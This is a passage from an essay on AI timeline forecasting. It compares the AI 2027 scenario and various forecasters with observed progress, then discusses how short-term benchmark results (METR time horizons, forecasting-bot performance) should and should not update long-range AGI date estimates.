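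Stretching the scenario to match the slower pace gives new dates. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its scenario reaches superintelligence about 33 months later, at the end of 2027. That would take 51 months at 65% of the pace, ending in mid-2029, or 44 months at 75%, ending in December 2028. Kokotajlo's median was a year later than the scenario, so he expected events to run somewhat behind it.

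Part of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point. In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project blog, the forecasters explain that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, before METR published a study measuring this. By late 2025, the speed-up had only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the year. Because this error was about conditions at the time, it is weaker evidence of how well they predict the rate of change.

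In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He says his own 2025 forecasts were also too slow.

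This ranking comes from a single period of fast progress, when people who habitually expect fast progress will look best, even though they would look worst in a slow year.

At least one dispute about a date has already been largely settled. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen said one to two years, as the Forecasting Research Institute recounted that October. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so for those questions Cowen's range was right and Silver's was far too late. Silver could reply that the systems still do worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

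### From next year to the distant date

People who forecast AI well a year ahead may also forecast it well over decades, because some of the same beliefs go into both forecasts. A question about algorithms in 2022, for example, could have exposed the main error in the Bio Anchors report within two years. Habits may also carry over, so someone whose one-year ranges are too narrow probably has thirty-year ranges that are too narrow.

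The objection is that the distant date also depends on things that no short-term question tests. A simple way to see this is to write

wait = distance / speed

where distance is how much progress AI still needs and speed is how fast it is progressing. Questions about next year's benchmarks mostly test beliefs about speed. Suppose a forecaster's 80% range has a width ratio of 10 for distance and 3 for speed, and that the two are independent and lognormal. The ratio for the wait is then about 12.8. If short-term questions revealed the speed exactly, it would fall only to 10. But if AI turned out to be progressing twice as fast as the forecaster thought, the median wait would halve. Short-term results can justify a large shift in the centre of a range while doing little to narrow it.

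METR's November results show why the distance is so uncertain. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, and progress there has been fast. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone could have predicted every coding benchmark correctly and still have no idea when models will improve at this kind of judgment.

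A forecaster can also be right about a benchmark but wrong about the work it is supposed to represent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter task lengths than METR's chart. He says the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the panel's low forecasts of METR's horizon may be weaker evidence about its AGI dates than the size of the miss suggests. His evidence doesn't cover Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

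The nuclear experts Tetlock studied kept most of their advantage at 25 years, while the border experts had lost most of theirs. The record of older forecasts is therefore inconclusive, because nobody knows which of the two cases AI resembles.

Forecasters can make short-term results a more reliable guide to a long-range forecast by stating in advance what those results would mean. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given certain evaluation results.

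Suppose two forecasters each give a 50% chance that AI arrives before 2035, and an AI system then reaches an eight-hour horizon this year. The first had said this result was 60% likely if AI arrives before 2035 and 30% likely if it arrives later, so their 50% should rise to 67%. The second had said 60% and 50%, so theirs should rise only to 55%. Both had given the result roughly even odds, but they disagreed about what it would imply for 2035. Unless forecasters write these figures down before the result, they can interpret it afterward to fit their original date.
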